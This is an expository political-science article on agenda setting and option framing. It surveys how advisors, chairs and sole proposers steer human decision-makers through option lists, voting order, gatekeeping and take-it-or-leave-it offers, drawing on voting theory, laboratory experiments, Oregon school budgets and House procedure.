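# Agenda Setting and Option Framing: How Advisors Gain Power over Decision-Makers

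## How choosing the options differs from arguing for one

Agenda setting means deciding which options decision-makers consider and in what order they compare them. Option framing means describing those options. Staff usually do both, because presidents, ministers and chief executives seldom have time to draw up their own options. They choose from the ones they are given, so an advisor who prepares the options can affect the decision without recommending anything.

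In the wars since 2001, Pentagon officials have often offered presidents improbable options to make the others look more palatable, according to Firstpost. After Iranian-led violence in Iraq, officials briefed President Donald Trump on possible responses. According to a senior official quoted in The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020), one slide listed several follow-up steps, including targeting Qassem Soleimani, the head of the elite Quds Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Firstpost reported that officials had included killing him as the most extreme response. Trump rejected that option on 28 December 2019 and authorised airstrikes on an Iranian-backed militia instead. A few days later, after watching television reports of attacks on the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose it, surprising the people who had briefed him.

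Trump chose freely from a list that he had not written. The people who wrote it did not get the choice they expected, so controlling a list of options is not the same as controlling the choice. The list was not the only influence on him either, since The Day's official also credits the Iran hawks among his advisers. Still, some of the responsibility lies with the people who wrote the list. *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani*, by Friend, Karlin and Schulman, argues that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. The drawback of this remedy is that the official who removes the bad options also decides which ones are bad.

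Four terms make cases like this easier to compare. An option memo is a document describing a problem and the courses of action a decision-maker is to choose from. The agenda is the set of options up for decision, and the order and grouping in which people compare them. The agenda setter is the person, body or system that determines the agenda. The fallback is what happens if nobody adopts any proposal. In the Soleimani case, the slide was the option memo, the officials behind it were the agenda setter, and the fallback was to do nothing beyond the airstrikes. Miller (2015) points out in the teaching text *Complexities of Majority Voting* that doing nothing is almost always available even though no one proposes it. It usually preserves the status quo, but it can also restore an earlier arrangement, such as a pre-set level of taxation.

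### Options, arguments and orders

Suppose a mayor must decide whether to repair, replace or close an ageing bridge. Her chief engineer wants it repaired, and he has several ways to bring that about.

- Persuasion: he tells her that repair buys the most years of use for the money, and explains why.
- False information: he quotes her twice the true price of a new bridge.
- Flattery: he tells her that a mayor with her eye for waste will see the point of repair at once.
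- Formal authority: the law lets him order urgent repairs himself, and he signs the order.
- Control of options: he sends her a memo that compares repair with closure and leaves replacement out.

Every sentence in that memo can be true. The memo need not contain a recommendation, and the mayor does make the choice.

The engineer's memo does not fit easily into older accounts of power. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use "power" only for compliance won by threatening sanctions, and "influence" for compliance without a threat. By "authority" they mean that a person obeys because the demand seems reasonable by her own values, so the term does not refer to the engineer's legal right to sign an order. "Manipulation" is the closest fit, since a manipulated person complies without recognising the source or the exact nature of the demand. But they also hold that a manipulated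 person has no choice of action, and the mayor can choose between two options.

Bachrach and Baratz also discuss the sociologist Robert Bierstedt, who had defined force as the reduction of someone's alternatives, with "your money or your life" as his example. They disagree, because a victim who hands over his wallet has weighed the threat and complied. In their view the robber has exercised power, and he uses force only if he has to kill for the money. The engineer threatens no one. Bachrach and Baratz's scheme has no proper place for shortening a list without a threat when the other person remains free to choose, which is a good reason to study it separately.

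### Early statements of the idea

The best-known early statement comes from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), who declared in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He gave the fuller argument in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, part of his book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (Schattschneider, 1960). There he compares the electorate to a circle with a line through it. The line represents whatever people are fighting about, and it determines who sides with whom. Redrawing it at another angle puts old enemies on the same side and creates a new majority from the same electorate. In one of his examples, from the 1890s, opponents of the Populists, a radical farmers' movement, revived the old antagonism between the sections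 of the country and so split the movement's western branch from its southern one.

By "alternatives" he meant conflicts, not the items in a memo. Applying his sentence to an advisor's list requires the added premise that the leader treats the list as all the available options. He also offered the address as a way of looking at politics that nobody can prove. Part of his argument still applies easily to advisors. He thought one conclusive way to stop a conflict from growing was to provide no arena for it, or to create no public agency with the power to act on it. As he put it, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." William Riker later coined the word heresthetic for winning by restructuring a choice without changing anyone's preferences.

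Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used Schattschneider's remark to criticize how their colleagues measured power. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Robert Dahl had looked at who successfully started policies and who vetoed them. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method misses anyone who works to keep an issue from coming up. Their example was Mayor Richard Lee and the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl concluded that it had virtually no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it just as plausible that the commission was so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike.

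The same silence is consistent with both readings. Bachrach and Baratz themselves say that the manoeuvre, when most successful, cannot be traced to a decision on any specific issue. We would need to know what Lee had considered and dropped to tell which reading is right.

Their 1963 article named the practice "nondecision-making", meaning the restriction of actual decisions to "safe" issues. It also warned against seeing power where there is none. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see every one of them pass, but that doesn't give him power over Congress. Likewise, an advisor whose proposals the boss always adopts may be steering him, or she may just be good at guessing what he wants.

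### A vote among three people

The theory is exact for groups that vote, and a small example can show most of it. In this example, a council of three decides about the bridge instead of the mayor.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repair | replace | close |
| Ben | replace | close | repair |
| Carla | close | replace | repair |

Each member can compare any two options and ranks them consistently, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the council votes on the options two at a time, replacement beats repair by 2 to 1, with the votes of Ben and Carla, and closure by 2 to 1, with the votes of Ana and Ben. An option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher. Replacement is the Condorcet winner here, so although only Ben ranks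 it first, it will win whatever order the chair chooses, as long as the members vote by their true preferences.

Change one detail. Carla still wants the bridge closed, but she decides that if it stays open the town should spend as little as possible on it, so she now ranks repair above replacement. The three votes come out like this:

- Repair beats replacement, 2 to 1 (Ana and Carla).
- Replacement beats closure, 2 to 1 (Ana and Ben).
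- Closure beats repair, 2 to 1 (Ben and Carla).

This is a majority cycle. Whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another, so there is no longer a fact about which option the council as a whole likes best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same pattern for a group split into thirds, and concludes that a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when every individual's are consistent.

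Suppose the chair puts repair against replacement and then puts the winner against closure. Under sincere voting, members back the option they prefer in each vote. Repair wins the first vote but loses the second to closure, Ana's last choice. She can do better by strategic voting, which means voting against her true preference at one stage to get a better final result. If she backs replacement in the first vote, she and Ben have enough votes to pass it and then to defeat closure. The final result is Ana's second choice and Carla's last, and Carla can't prevent it because the other two outvote her both times.

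Strategic voting is difficult because Ana has to know how the others rank the options and has to cast a vote that misrepresents her own preferences. Miller's real example is a 1950s bill to give federal money to American schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell moved an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. Members of Congress adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill, which left the fallback of no federal aid in place. Northern Democrats could have saved the aid by voting against the amendment, even though they agreed with it, but Miller notes that this might well have angered their liberal and African-American constituents.

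Members may not notice that they are in a cycle, because with three options the council holds only two votes and never holds the third, which would expose the inconsistency. However, according to the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government, virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner, and voters' preferences in partisan elections largely line up from left to right. This finding about large electorates is weaker evidence about a committee of seven comparing options that a staff member picked for them, but it is still a reason not to assume that cycles are normal.

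When one option is a Condorcet winner, the order of these two-way votes cannot change what a sincere council chooses, but omitting that option can. In the original table, replacement beats every other option. Without it, closure beats repair by 2 to 1.

### Why control of options works

Controlling the options can work because group members disagree. In the cycle example, the council chair relies on different majorities favouring different options. She does not need anyone to be ignorant or confused, so telling the members more about bridges would weaken her position only if it changed how they rank the options.

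Controlling the options can also work because the decision-maker does not know what is missing. The mayor who reads the engineer's memo might have chosen a new bridge if the engineer had listed one. This effect does not depend on disagreement, and in this case more information would correct it.

Choosing the options can also influence a decision because people's choices depend on how options are presented. An extreme option may make the one next to it look moderate. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. It can occur without a divided group or a missing option.

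Evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence for the others. Suppose the mayor decides alone, prefers replacement to repair and repair to closure, and now has a complete list of options from the engineer. He can still choose the order in which she compares them, but she will end up with replacement in every case. If she starts with closure and repair, for example, she keeps repair and then drops it for replacement. The order makes no difference because a single consistent ranking cannot form a cycle, and the engineer has no rival majority to assemble. He also cannot gain anything by omission, because the list is complete.

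The advisor can then influence the mayor only through how he presents the options. If her ranking stays the same however he words and arranges the memo, that won't work either. But many people work out what they prefer as they read, and then an option's wording and the other options listed with it may matter a great deal.

So a theorem about committees does not necessarily apply to a president, even though both choose from a list. Trump held no vote on Soleimani, so there was no majority to split. If the officials listed the killing to make milder steps look better, they were relying on presentation, and the tactic failed. But presidents do not always decide alone. *Framing the National Interest* (Maoz, 1990) explores the possibility that members of foreign-policy groups switch their choices during discussion, without changing their preferences, because someone in the room is manipulating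 the process. When a president waits for the cabinet to agree before acting, its members' disagreements matter again, and so does who decides what they discuss first.

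## The order in which a group votes

When a council's preferences form a majority cycle, its chair can pick the winner by picking the order of the votes. In the bridge cycle, repair beats replacement, replacement beats closure, and closure beats repair. If the chair wants closure, she needs it to face repair in the final vote, so she opens with repair against replacement, which repair wins. If she wants repair, she opens with replacement against closure, and if she wants replacement, she opens with closure against repair. In each case her favourite enters last and wins 2 to 1 without her having to argue for it.

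The plan works only on members who vote for the option they prefer in each round without considering later rounds. Ana has already upset one of these orders by looking ahead. Theorists have argued since the 1970s about how much power the chair keeps when every member looks ahead as she does.

### Short-sighted voters

With three options, the chair can reach only three results. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) instead treats options as points in a space, such as budgets that can differ in several amounts at once. A chair facing short-sighted voters can then get any result she likes by putting the right proposals to a vote in the right order.

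Suppose the council is deciding how much to spend on roads and schools. Ana's ideal is $40 million for each. Ben's is $60 million for roads and $40 million for schools, and Carla's is the reverse. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal. The chair makes three proposals, one after another.

| Budget (roads, schools) | Ana's distance from her ideal | Ben's distance | Carla's distance | In favour |
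|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 (current) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | |
| 45, 36 | 6.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | Ana, Ben |
| 63, 54 | 26.9 | 14.3 | 23.8 | Ben, Carla |
| 18, 54 | 26.1 | 44.3 | 22.8 | Ana, Carla |

Every proposal passes 2 to 1, and after three votes all three members are further from their ideals than when they started. Each time, the chair proposes a change that gives two members a small gain and the third a heavy loss. The loser is then so badly off that she will vote for almost any change.

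*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) showed that such paths link almost any two points under weak conditions. Voters' preferences must vary without sudden jumps, and no two voters may have the same preferences, even over a small region. McKelvey added that an agenda can end at a point that every voter likes less than some alternative, as in the table.

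The theorem guarantees that a path exists, but the chair still has to find it. In the example, the first proposal would fail if Ben's ideal for schools were 41 instead of 40. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a group towards the centre of the space is much easier than moving it away, so they expect plausible agendas to end near the middle.

### Voters who look ahead

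Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast modeled voters who anticipate later votes, first in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) and then in a 1984 article. In the 1984 version, the agenda setter fixes her list of proposals in advance, and the group votes on each one against the winner of the previous vote. She can now reach a policy only if it beats the fallback or beats something that beats the fallback, so a longer chain of proposals, each beating the one before, no longer helps her.

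They call this obstacle covering. One policy covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. The setter cannot reach any policy that the fallback covers.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the limit with an example that has four policies, with z as the fallback. The setter makes the proposals but has no vote.

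| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

In majority votes, w beats x, x beats y, y beats both z and w, and z beats both w and x. If the voters are short-sighted, the setter proposes y, then x, then w. All three proposals pass, and she gets her favourite, w, although every voter prefers z.

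If the voters look ahead, the same list gives her only y. They see that x would lose to w in the last round, so choosing x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w. Her best fixed list is x followed by y. If x fails in the first round, y will beat z in the second, so the first vote is in effect between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so x wins. She cannot get w, because only y beats z, and y also beats w.

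The limit also depends on the kind of agenda. Some legislatures vote yes or no on each proposal in turn and stop at the first one they accept. Under that rule, a fixed list of w, x, y gives the setter w even when the voters look ahead, because rejecting w would lead to x, which Voters 1 and 3 like less. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz argued more generally in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that earlier theorists had studied one type of agenda, and that the setter's influence grows when the model includes the other types that Congress and other bodies use.

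### A setter who adapts to each vote

In practice, chairs rarely fix every proposal before the first vote. Ali and colleagues model a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. This gives her flexibility, but she can no longer commit to later proposals in advance, so voters won't believe any threat she would not want to carry out.

In the example, she does best by always proposing her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. With one round left, this moves the group from z to y, from y to x, or from x to w. Voters who know this can work out the outcome from any starting policy.

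| Current policy | Result with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

When the group starts at z with three rounds left, the setter proposes y. If the voters accept it, they hold y with two rounds left and end at w. If they reject it, they hold z with two rounds left and end at x. The vote on y is therefore a choice between w and x, and y passes because voters 1 and 3 prefer w. The next two votes are also choices between w and x, and the same two voters carry them. The setter makes the same proposals that worked on short-sighted voters, even though these voters foresee the outcome.

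The voters would all be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept z. But a pact to do so would fail in the last round, because the setter would then propose y, which Voters 2 and 3 prefer to z.

The result depends on a condition Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy except the setter's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. If the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the setter to get her favourite from any starting point, given enough rounds. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough.

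The condition fails, for example, if majorities instead prefer x to w, x to z, and w to y. Once the group reaches x, a majority will reject any change the setter would prefer, and a group that starts at z ends at x however many rounds there are. The setter would do better with a fixed list. If she committed to proposing w and then y, the voters would accept w to avoid y. Without that commitment, they would reject w because they know she would propose x in the second round, since she prefers it to y.

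#### Dimensions and deadlines

When policies vary along a single dimension, such as total spending, the setter cannot move the group to a policy she prefers if the starting policy lies between her ideal and the median voter's. With two dimensions, she still fails from some starting policies if her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span. With three or more, she can succeed from any starting policy except her ideal, for almost any arrangement of ideals, so she has a reason to combine a simple question with unrelated ones.

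The geometric argument starts from a policy other than the setter's ideal and considers small sideways moves, neither towards that ideal nor away from it. In three dimensions these moves form a plane, and some majority will almost always prefer one of them to the starting policy. That move barely hurts the setter, because her loss shrinks with the square of its length. She can then add a slight shift towards her ideal, large enough to outweigh this loss but small enough to keep the majority.

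Side payments have a similar effect. A setter who can move money among the members can manipulate any question, and under majority rule three rounds are enough.

The model's most surprising result is that the setter gets her ideal outcome even when the voters' ideals lie close together and far from hers. According to McKelvey's later paper *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986), as Ali and colleagues report it, she could hardly have moved these voters with a fixed agenda. A real committee seems unlikely to give way so completely. The model assumes that only the setter may make proposals, that everyone knows everyone's preferences, and that the voters cannot make a binding agreement. The first assumption fails wherever members have an ordinary right to move amendments.

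The setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues compare their result with a process that ends only when the setter re-proposes the current policy or the voters reject a proposal. In that process, a setter who starts from z can get no further than y, because if the voters moved on to x, she would go straight on to w, and a majority prefers y to w. A final round lets her reach x because the voters can believe she will stop there. She therefore does best with several rounds and a known end, and may gain from creating a crisis or attaching her question to something with a date, such as raising the debt ceiling.

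#### Groups without a cycle

Changing the order of two-way votes gains nothing when a group always has a Condorcet winner, but Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that such a group is exposed to lobbying. Their committee chooses a policy repeatedly and learns about each policy by trying it. Suppose it would choose policy B today, but a lobby pushes it into trying A. The trial changes members' opinions of A only, so B still beats every untried policy. The next choice must therefore be A or B, and the lobby cannot have hurt A's chances by forcing the trial. If majority preferences cycle, the trial might instead lead to some policy C, and the committee might choose A less often as a result.

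Anesi and Yu conclude that every institution of this type can be manipulated by one route or the other. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because although they show that pressure on a committee with a stable majority does not backfire, a lobby still has to find a way to apply it.

### The flying club

Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, and his co-author Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Early meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine say they had preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. In *Dimensions of Parallelism* (1986), Plott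 describes an agenda designed to select the fleet one member liked best, and says nobody else in the club knew this.

Nobody can run two-way votes on hundreds of fleets, so the agenda was a series of questions, each dividing the remaining possibilities into groups. Even a Condorcet winner can lose under such an agenda. In the council's original preferences about the bridge, replacement beats both other options. Suppose the chair first asks, "Should we build a new bridge, yes or no?" If members vote for the side that contains their first choice, Ana (repair) and Carla (closure) both say no. That eliminates replacement, and closure then beats repair, so Ana's vote has helped produce the result she likes least.

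At the club's meeting, members tried to depart from the agenda, but the chairman blocked their motions. The board broke a tie in one vote. The club ended up with the fleet that the agenda was designed to produce. Members' answers to a later questionnaire about their preferences indicated that a different fleet was the Condorcet winner.

Plott writes that the question whether the agenda was responsible "can never be answered", so the case does not establish that the agenda kept the members from getting the fleet they wanted. The club met only once, and nobody knows what it would have chosen under another agenda. The designer was using an untested theory and knew little about most members' preferences. The questionnaire came after the decision and yielded data on only some of the members. The board also had a part in the result because of the tie.

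### Four agendas and a straw vote

Levine and Plott then ran a laboratory experiment so that they could keep preferences fixed and change the agenda. They tested four agendas, with 21 people and five options labeled only with letters, with no mention of aircraft. They paid each participant according to the option the group chose, and participants knew only their own payments. These payments roughly reproduced the preferences from the questionnaire, with some changes that made the group's choice harder to control through the agenda.

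Three of the four agendas produced the result that Levine and Plott intended. If all five options had been equally likely each time, the chance of three or more successes in four trials would have been about 3 per cent. Four trials is a small sample, but the comparison is good because different agendas led people with the same preferences to different choices.

A straw vote upset the fourth agenda because it let members see what the others wanted, which they hadn't known while their payments were private. In the bridge example, a show of hands would let Ana see that closure will beat repair once replacement is voted down, and she could then vote yes to a new bridge. An agenda of questions can fail if members can stop and find out what outcome it leads to, so its designer needs a chair who keeps them to it, as the chairman's rulings did at the flying club.

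Straw votes are an easy defence against an agenda that relies on members not knowing one another's preferences. They would not help the voters in Ali and colleagues' model, who lose even though they know everyone's preferences from the start. Those voters would need the right to make their own proposals, or a way to commit themselves to keeping the fallback.

Plott names two assumptions needed to apply the laboratory result to the club. The members' preferences must have been close to those in the experiment, and the members must have turned their preferences into votes as the participants did. More experiments can test other sets of preferences. The second assumption is harder to test, because club members argue, know each other and will meet again.

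### Later experiments

A chair can gain a different kind of power when members deal with each other repeatedly. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees of three vote on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. Many members supported a colleague's proposal in the hope of a favour in return, although purely selfish members who looked ahead would have rejected all three in any order. Early proposals benefited most from these hopes. With a chair and open ballots, members who would lose points from a proposal cast 75 per cent of their votes in favour when it came first and 28 per cent when it came third. With secret ballots, the figures were 45 and 20 per cent.

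Chairs understood the advantage and put their own proposal first in 61 per cent of cases. Some members whose proposals came last punished the chair for this, mainly when the ballot was secret, but too weakly to make the tactic unprofitable. The experiment had no majority cycle to exploit and nobody misunderstood the options, so it provides little evidence about McKelvey's theorem. It does show that going first can be an advantage even when the proposals do not compete.

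*Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob, 2017) is a closer test of the flying-club idea. Ten people had to choose among fifteen options, and an administrator could neither remove an option nor pay for votes. He could only divide the people and the options between two subcommittees, each of which sent one winner to a final vote of all ten. Option A was the Condorcet winner for the whole group. To get option B, the administrator sent A to a subcommittee whose members preferred G, and sent B to one where it would win. The final vote was then between B and G, and B had a majority.

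Designs of this type produced the intended result in 27 of 30 decisions. In another version, only a subcommittee's chairperson could second a motion, and the administrator relied on choosing the right chairperson. This version often left several stable results within a subcommittee, so it produced the intended result in 10 of 30 decisions, close to the 12 that the theory predicted.

Plott and Merlob found that participants' motions and votes mostly fitted the short-sighted behaviour in McKelvey's model. But the set-up made foresight difficult, because participants could not talk and did not know one another's preferences. They also did not know that anyone was aiming at a particular result, and they thought the procedure was fair.

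## Withheld options and take-it-or-leave-it proposals

A chair who sets the order of votes works with options already up for decision, but two other powers apply earlier. Gatekeeping is the power to stop a group from considering an option. The sole right to propose lets one person make an offer that the group can only accept or reject. The same person often holds both, but the two powers have different effects.

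Suppose a town spends $40 million a year on its schools and will continue to do so unless a new budget passes. An official who can only block proposals can keep spending at $40 million but cannot change it. An official with the sole right to propose can raise it to a figure that a majority prefers. The power to block is therefore most useful to someone who likes the current budget, while the sole right to propose gives an official the most power when voters dislike that budget.

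### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget he can get. He proposes one budget to the voters. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect.

A voter's ideal budget is $50 million, and she dislikes a budget more the further it is from that figure in either direction. If the fallback is zero, she will accept anything up to $100 million, because $100 million is no further from her ideal than zero is. If the fallback is $40 million, she will accept no more than $60 million. If she is the median voter and the others also judge budgets by distance from their own ideals, everyone with a higher ideal will accept the $100 million and $60 million budgets too, so they will pass.

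| Fallback ($ million) | Budget the setter obtains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 (he proposes nothing) |

The median voter could hold out for 50, whatever the fallback, if anyone could propose a rival budget, but she can't when there is only one proposer. A setter may also want limited spending. One whose ideal budget is 70 gets exactly 70 whenever the fallback is 30 or less.

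Oddly, the model implies that voters may do better if the superintendent can levy some tax without asking them. If he can levy $40 million on his own authority, they end up with a budget of $60 million. If he needs their consent for every dollar, they end up with $100 million, because refusing would leave them with no schools.

Romer and Rosenthal apply the same reasoning to a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge, if it is worth building, does not depend on the state of the old one. But when only the department can make proposals, it can get a larger budget for the new bridge if the old one is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a budget that they all think is too large. This gives the department a reason to let the old bridge decay, though Romer and Rosenthal treat the fallback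 as outside the setter's control.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the setter knows what the voters want, calls only one vote and cannot make a second offer. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test because the fallback varied between school districts for reasons that had little to do with their current superintendents. The fallback was the amount a district could levy without a vote, which grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. In many districts, it was zero or close to zero.

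Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Where the fallback budget was just below that amount, superintendents proposed budgets 14 per cent higher than where it was just above it, after allowing for income, the local tax burden and family size. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent.

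Voters also underestimated the fallback, behaving as if almost none of their district's state aid existed. That aid averaged $229 per student, so in most districts voters who knew about it would have expected a fallback above the closure line. Better information could therefore have removed part of the setter's power. The rest would have remained, because voters who know that rejection will close the schools still have to choose between closing them and paying.

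The superintendents lacked the perfect information that the model assumes, and voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal. Oregon allowed further votes, and most of these superintendents asked for about the same amount again: 16 repeated the figure, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2 per cent. Every district eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the prospect of schools closing soon brought out more supporters and changed some voters' minds. If so, rejecting the first proposal did not necessarily get voters a better one.

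Districts with a low base in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways that the estimates missed. A change in Oregon law made a stronger test possible. In 1987 voters approved a "safety net" that let a district keep levying the previous year's tax after a defeat, according to Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*. Until then, defeats had shut schools in several districts. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, used the change to revisit the model and found, as the model predicts, that the higher fallback sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threat.

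By May 1989, Mathis reported, 48 districts had fallen back on the safety net. One of them, in Josephine County, had laid off 65 employees in two years and had no music, art or physical-education teachers. By removing the threat of closure, the law had also removed much of the reason to vote for an increase.

Large school districts seem to exploit their control over proposals more than small ones do. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts used low fallback budgets and implicit threats of school closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to spend. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

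Requiring voter approval can also lower spending. Feld and Matsusaka estimate that Swiss cantons spent 19 per cent less per head if they had to hold referendums on expenditures above a threshold, typically 2.5 million francs. A likely reason for the contrast is that the fallback is milder. If Swiss voters reject a new road, they lose the road, but the schools stay open.

### Setters who had to bargain

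In small groups, the sole right to propose has proved weaker than the model implies. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, had five-person committees of business students choose a point on a plane. Each student earned credit towards a course grade based on how close the chosen point was to their own assigned ideal. In some committees any member could propose an amendment, while in others only one member, the convener, could put a motion to the vote. If no motion passed, the committee got a point far from everyone's ideal.

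Conveners who could make one final offer did not obtain their own ideal. They should have, because the fallback was so bad that every other member preferred the convener's ideal to it. Without a convener, committees settled within a few units of the Condorcet winner. In the eight committees whose convener had an ideal 131 units from that point, the choice moved towards his ideal by a little over a third of the distance on average. One committee's choice did not move at all, and the largest move was less than two-thirds of the distance.

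The convener could block any motion he disliked but could not stop the others from holding out for a better one, so Kormendi and Plott had expected results somewhere between the two points. Their committees met without supervision, so nobody can rule out side deals.

In the early 1980s, Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller reached a similar conclusion in another experiment with a monopoly setter. The setter had real influence on the outcome, but had to bargain for the voters' support and could not impose the extreme result the model predicts.

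A minister can negotiate with her adviser, as five students around a table could, whereas thousands of Oregon voters could not negotiate with their superintendent. If she gets only one proposal, she can ask for another, so her position is closer to the students' than to the voters', unless a deadline forces her to decide at once.

### Committees that keep bills from the floor

A legislative committee may be able to block a bill but not dictate its content. In 1983 Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay worked out what such a committee should do if it looks ahead. The answer depends on whether the other members can amend the bill once the committee releases it (an open rule) or have to vote on it as it stands (a closed rule).

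Suppose the median member of the whole chamber wants a policy of 50 and the committee wants 70. Under an open rule, members will amend any bill to 50, so the committee should release a bill only if it prefers 50 to the existing policy.

| Existing policy | Result under an open rule | Result under a closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 (committee blocks) | 60 (committee blocks) |
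| 80 | 80 (committee blocks) | 70 |

A closed rule makes the committee Romer and Rosenthal's setter. This leaves the chamber worse off when the existing policy is 20 or 40. But when the existing policy is 80, everyone from the median member to the committee prefers 70, and they can't get it under an open rule. The committee won't release a bill at 70 because it knows that members would amend it to 50, which the committee likes less than 80. A short-sighted committee would release the bill and end up with 50.

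In the US House of Representatives, the Rules Committee drafts a special rule for most major bills, which sets the time for debate and the amendments that members may offer. A closed rule allows no amendments. The House must approve each special rule by majority vote, so a committee can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer only when a majority agrees to let it. The last row of the table shows one reason a majority might agree.

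Some political scientists doubt that legislatures ever grant a pure right to block. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel argue in *Gatekeeping* that giving the same person a veto works better. Suppose the gatekeeper's ideal is 20, the median member's is 50 and the existing policy is 0. The gatekeeper blocks, because opening the question would lead to 50, which is further from her ideal than 0. If she had a veto at the end instead, the chamber could offer her 35, which both sides would prefer to 0. Crombez and colleagues examined the written rules of institutions and found formal gatekeeping rights "rare or nonexistent".

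*The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) also traces much of a committee's power to the end of the legislative process. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference of members from both chambers settles the differences, and committee members usually take part. Colleagues who force a bill out of a committee may therefore face that committee's members again in conference, which would help explain why they so seldom try.

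### Party control and the roll rate

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party as a whole holds the power to block bills, which they call negative agenda control. In their account, the party's leaders and committee chairs keep a bill off the floor if most of the party would oppose it, even when a majority of the House would vote for it.

Cox and McCubbins' main measure is a party's roll rate, the share of final-passage votes on which a bill passes even though most of the party's members vote against it. They found that the majority party's roll rate in the House was only a few per cent, and the minority party's was many times as high.

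Keith Krehbiel, who co-wrote *Gatekeeping*, objected that the parties' roll rates would differ even if nobody blocked anything. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with the median member of the House at 55, the median of the majority party at 70 and the median of the minority party at 25. Suppose also that existing policies are spread evenly along the scale and the House moves them all to 55. The majority party would rather keep any policy between 55 and 85, so the House rolls the majority on 30 per cent of bills. The minority party would rather keep any policy below 55, so the House rolls the minority on 55 per cent.

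A majority roll rate of a few per cent is stronger evidence of blocking than the gap, because it is far below 30 per cent. But if the majority party's median were 57 instead of 70, its rate would fall to 4 per cent without any blocking. Roll rates also exclude bills that never reached a vote, which are the ones the theory is about.

### Discharge petitions

Krehbiel and others make the more basic objection that a House majority can take a bill away from the people blocking it. According to The Spokesman-Review, a discharge petition with 218 signatures can force a vote once a committee has held a bill for 30 days. If a majority can do this whenever it likes, leaders can block only the bills that a majority doesn't much want.

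According to Brookings figures reported by Leader's Edge (2026), only about 4 per cent of the 676 discharge petitions filed since 1935 gathered enough signatures, and seven bills became law this way. This record fits Krehbiel's view if majorities seldom wanted the blocked bills, and Cox and McCubbins's view if members wanted them but were afraid to sign. Members could fear signing because signatures are public and leaders can put pressure on them while a petition is still short of the required number.

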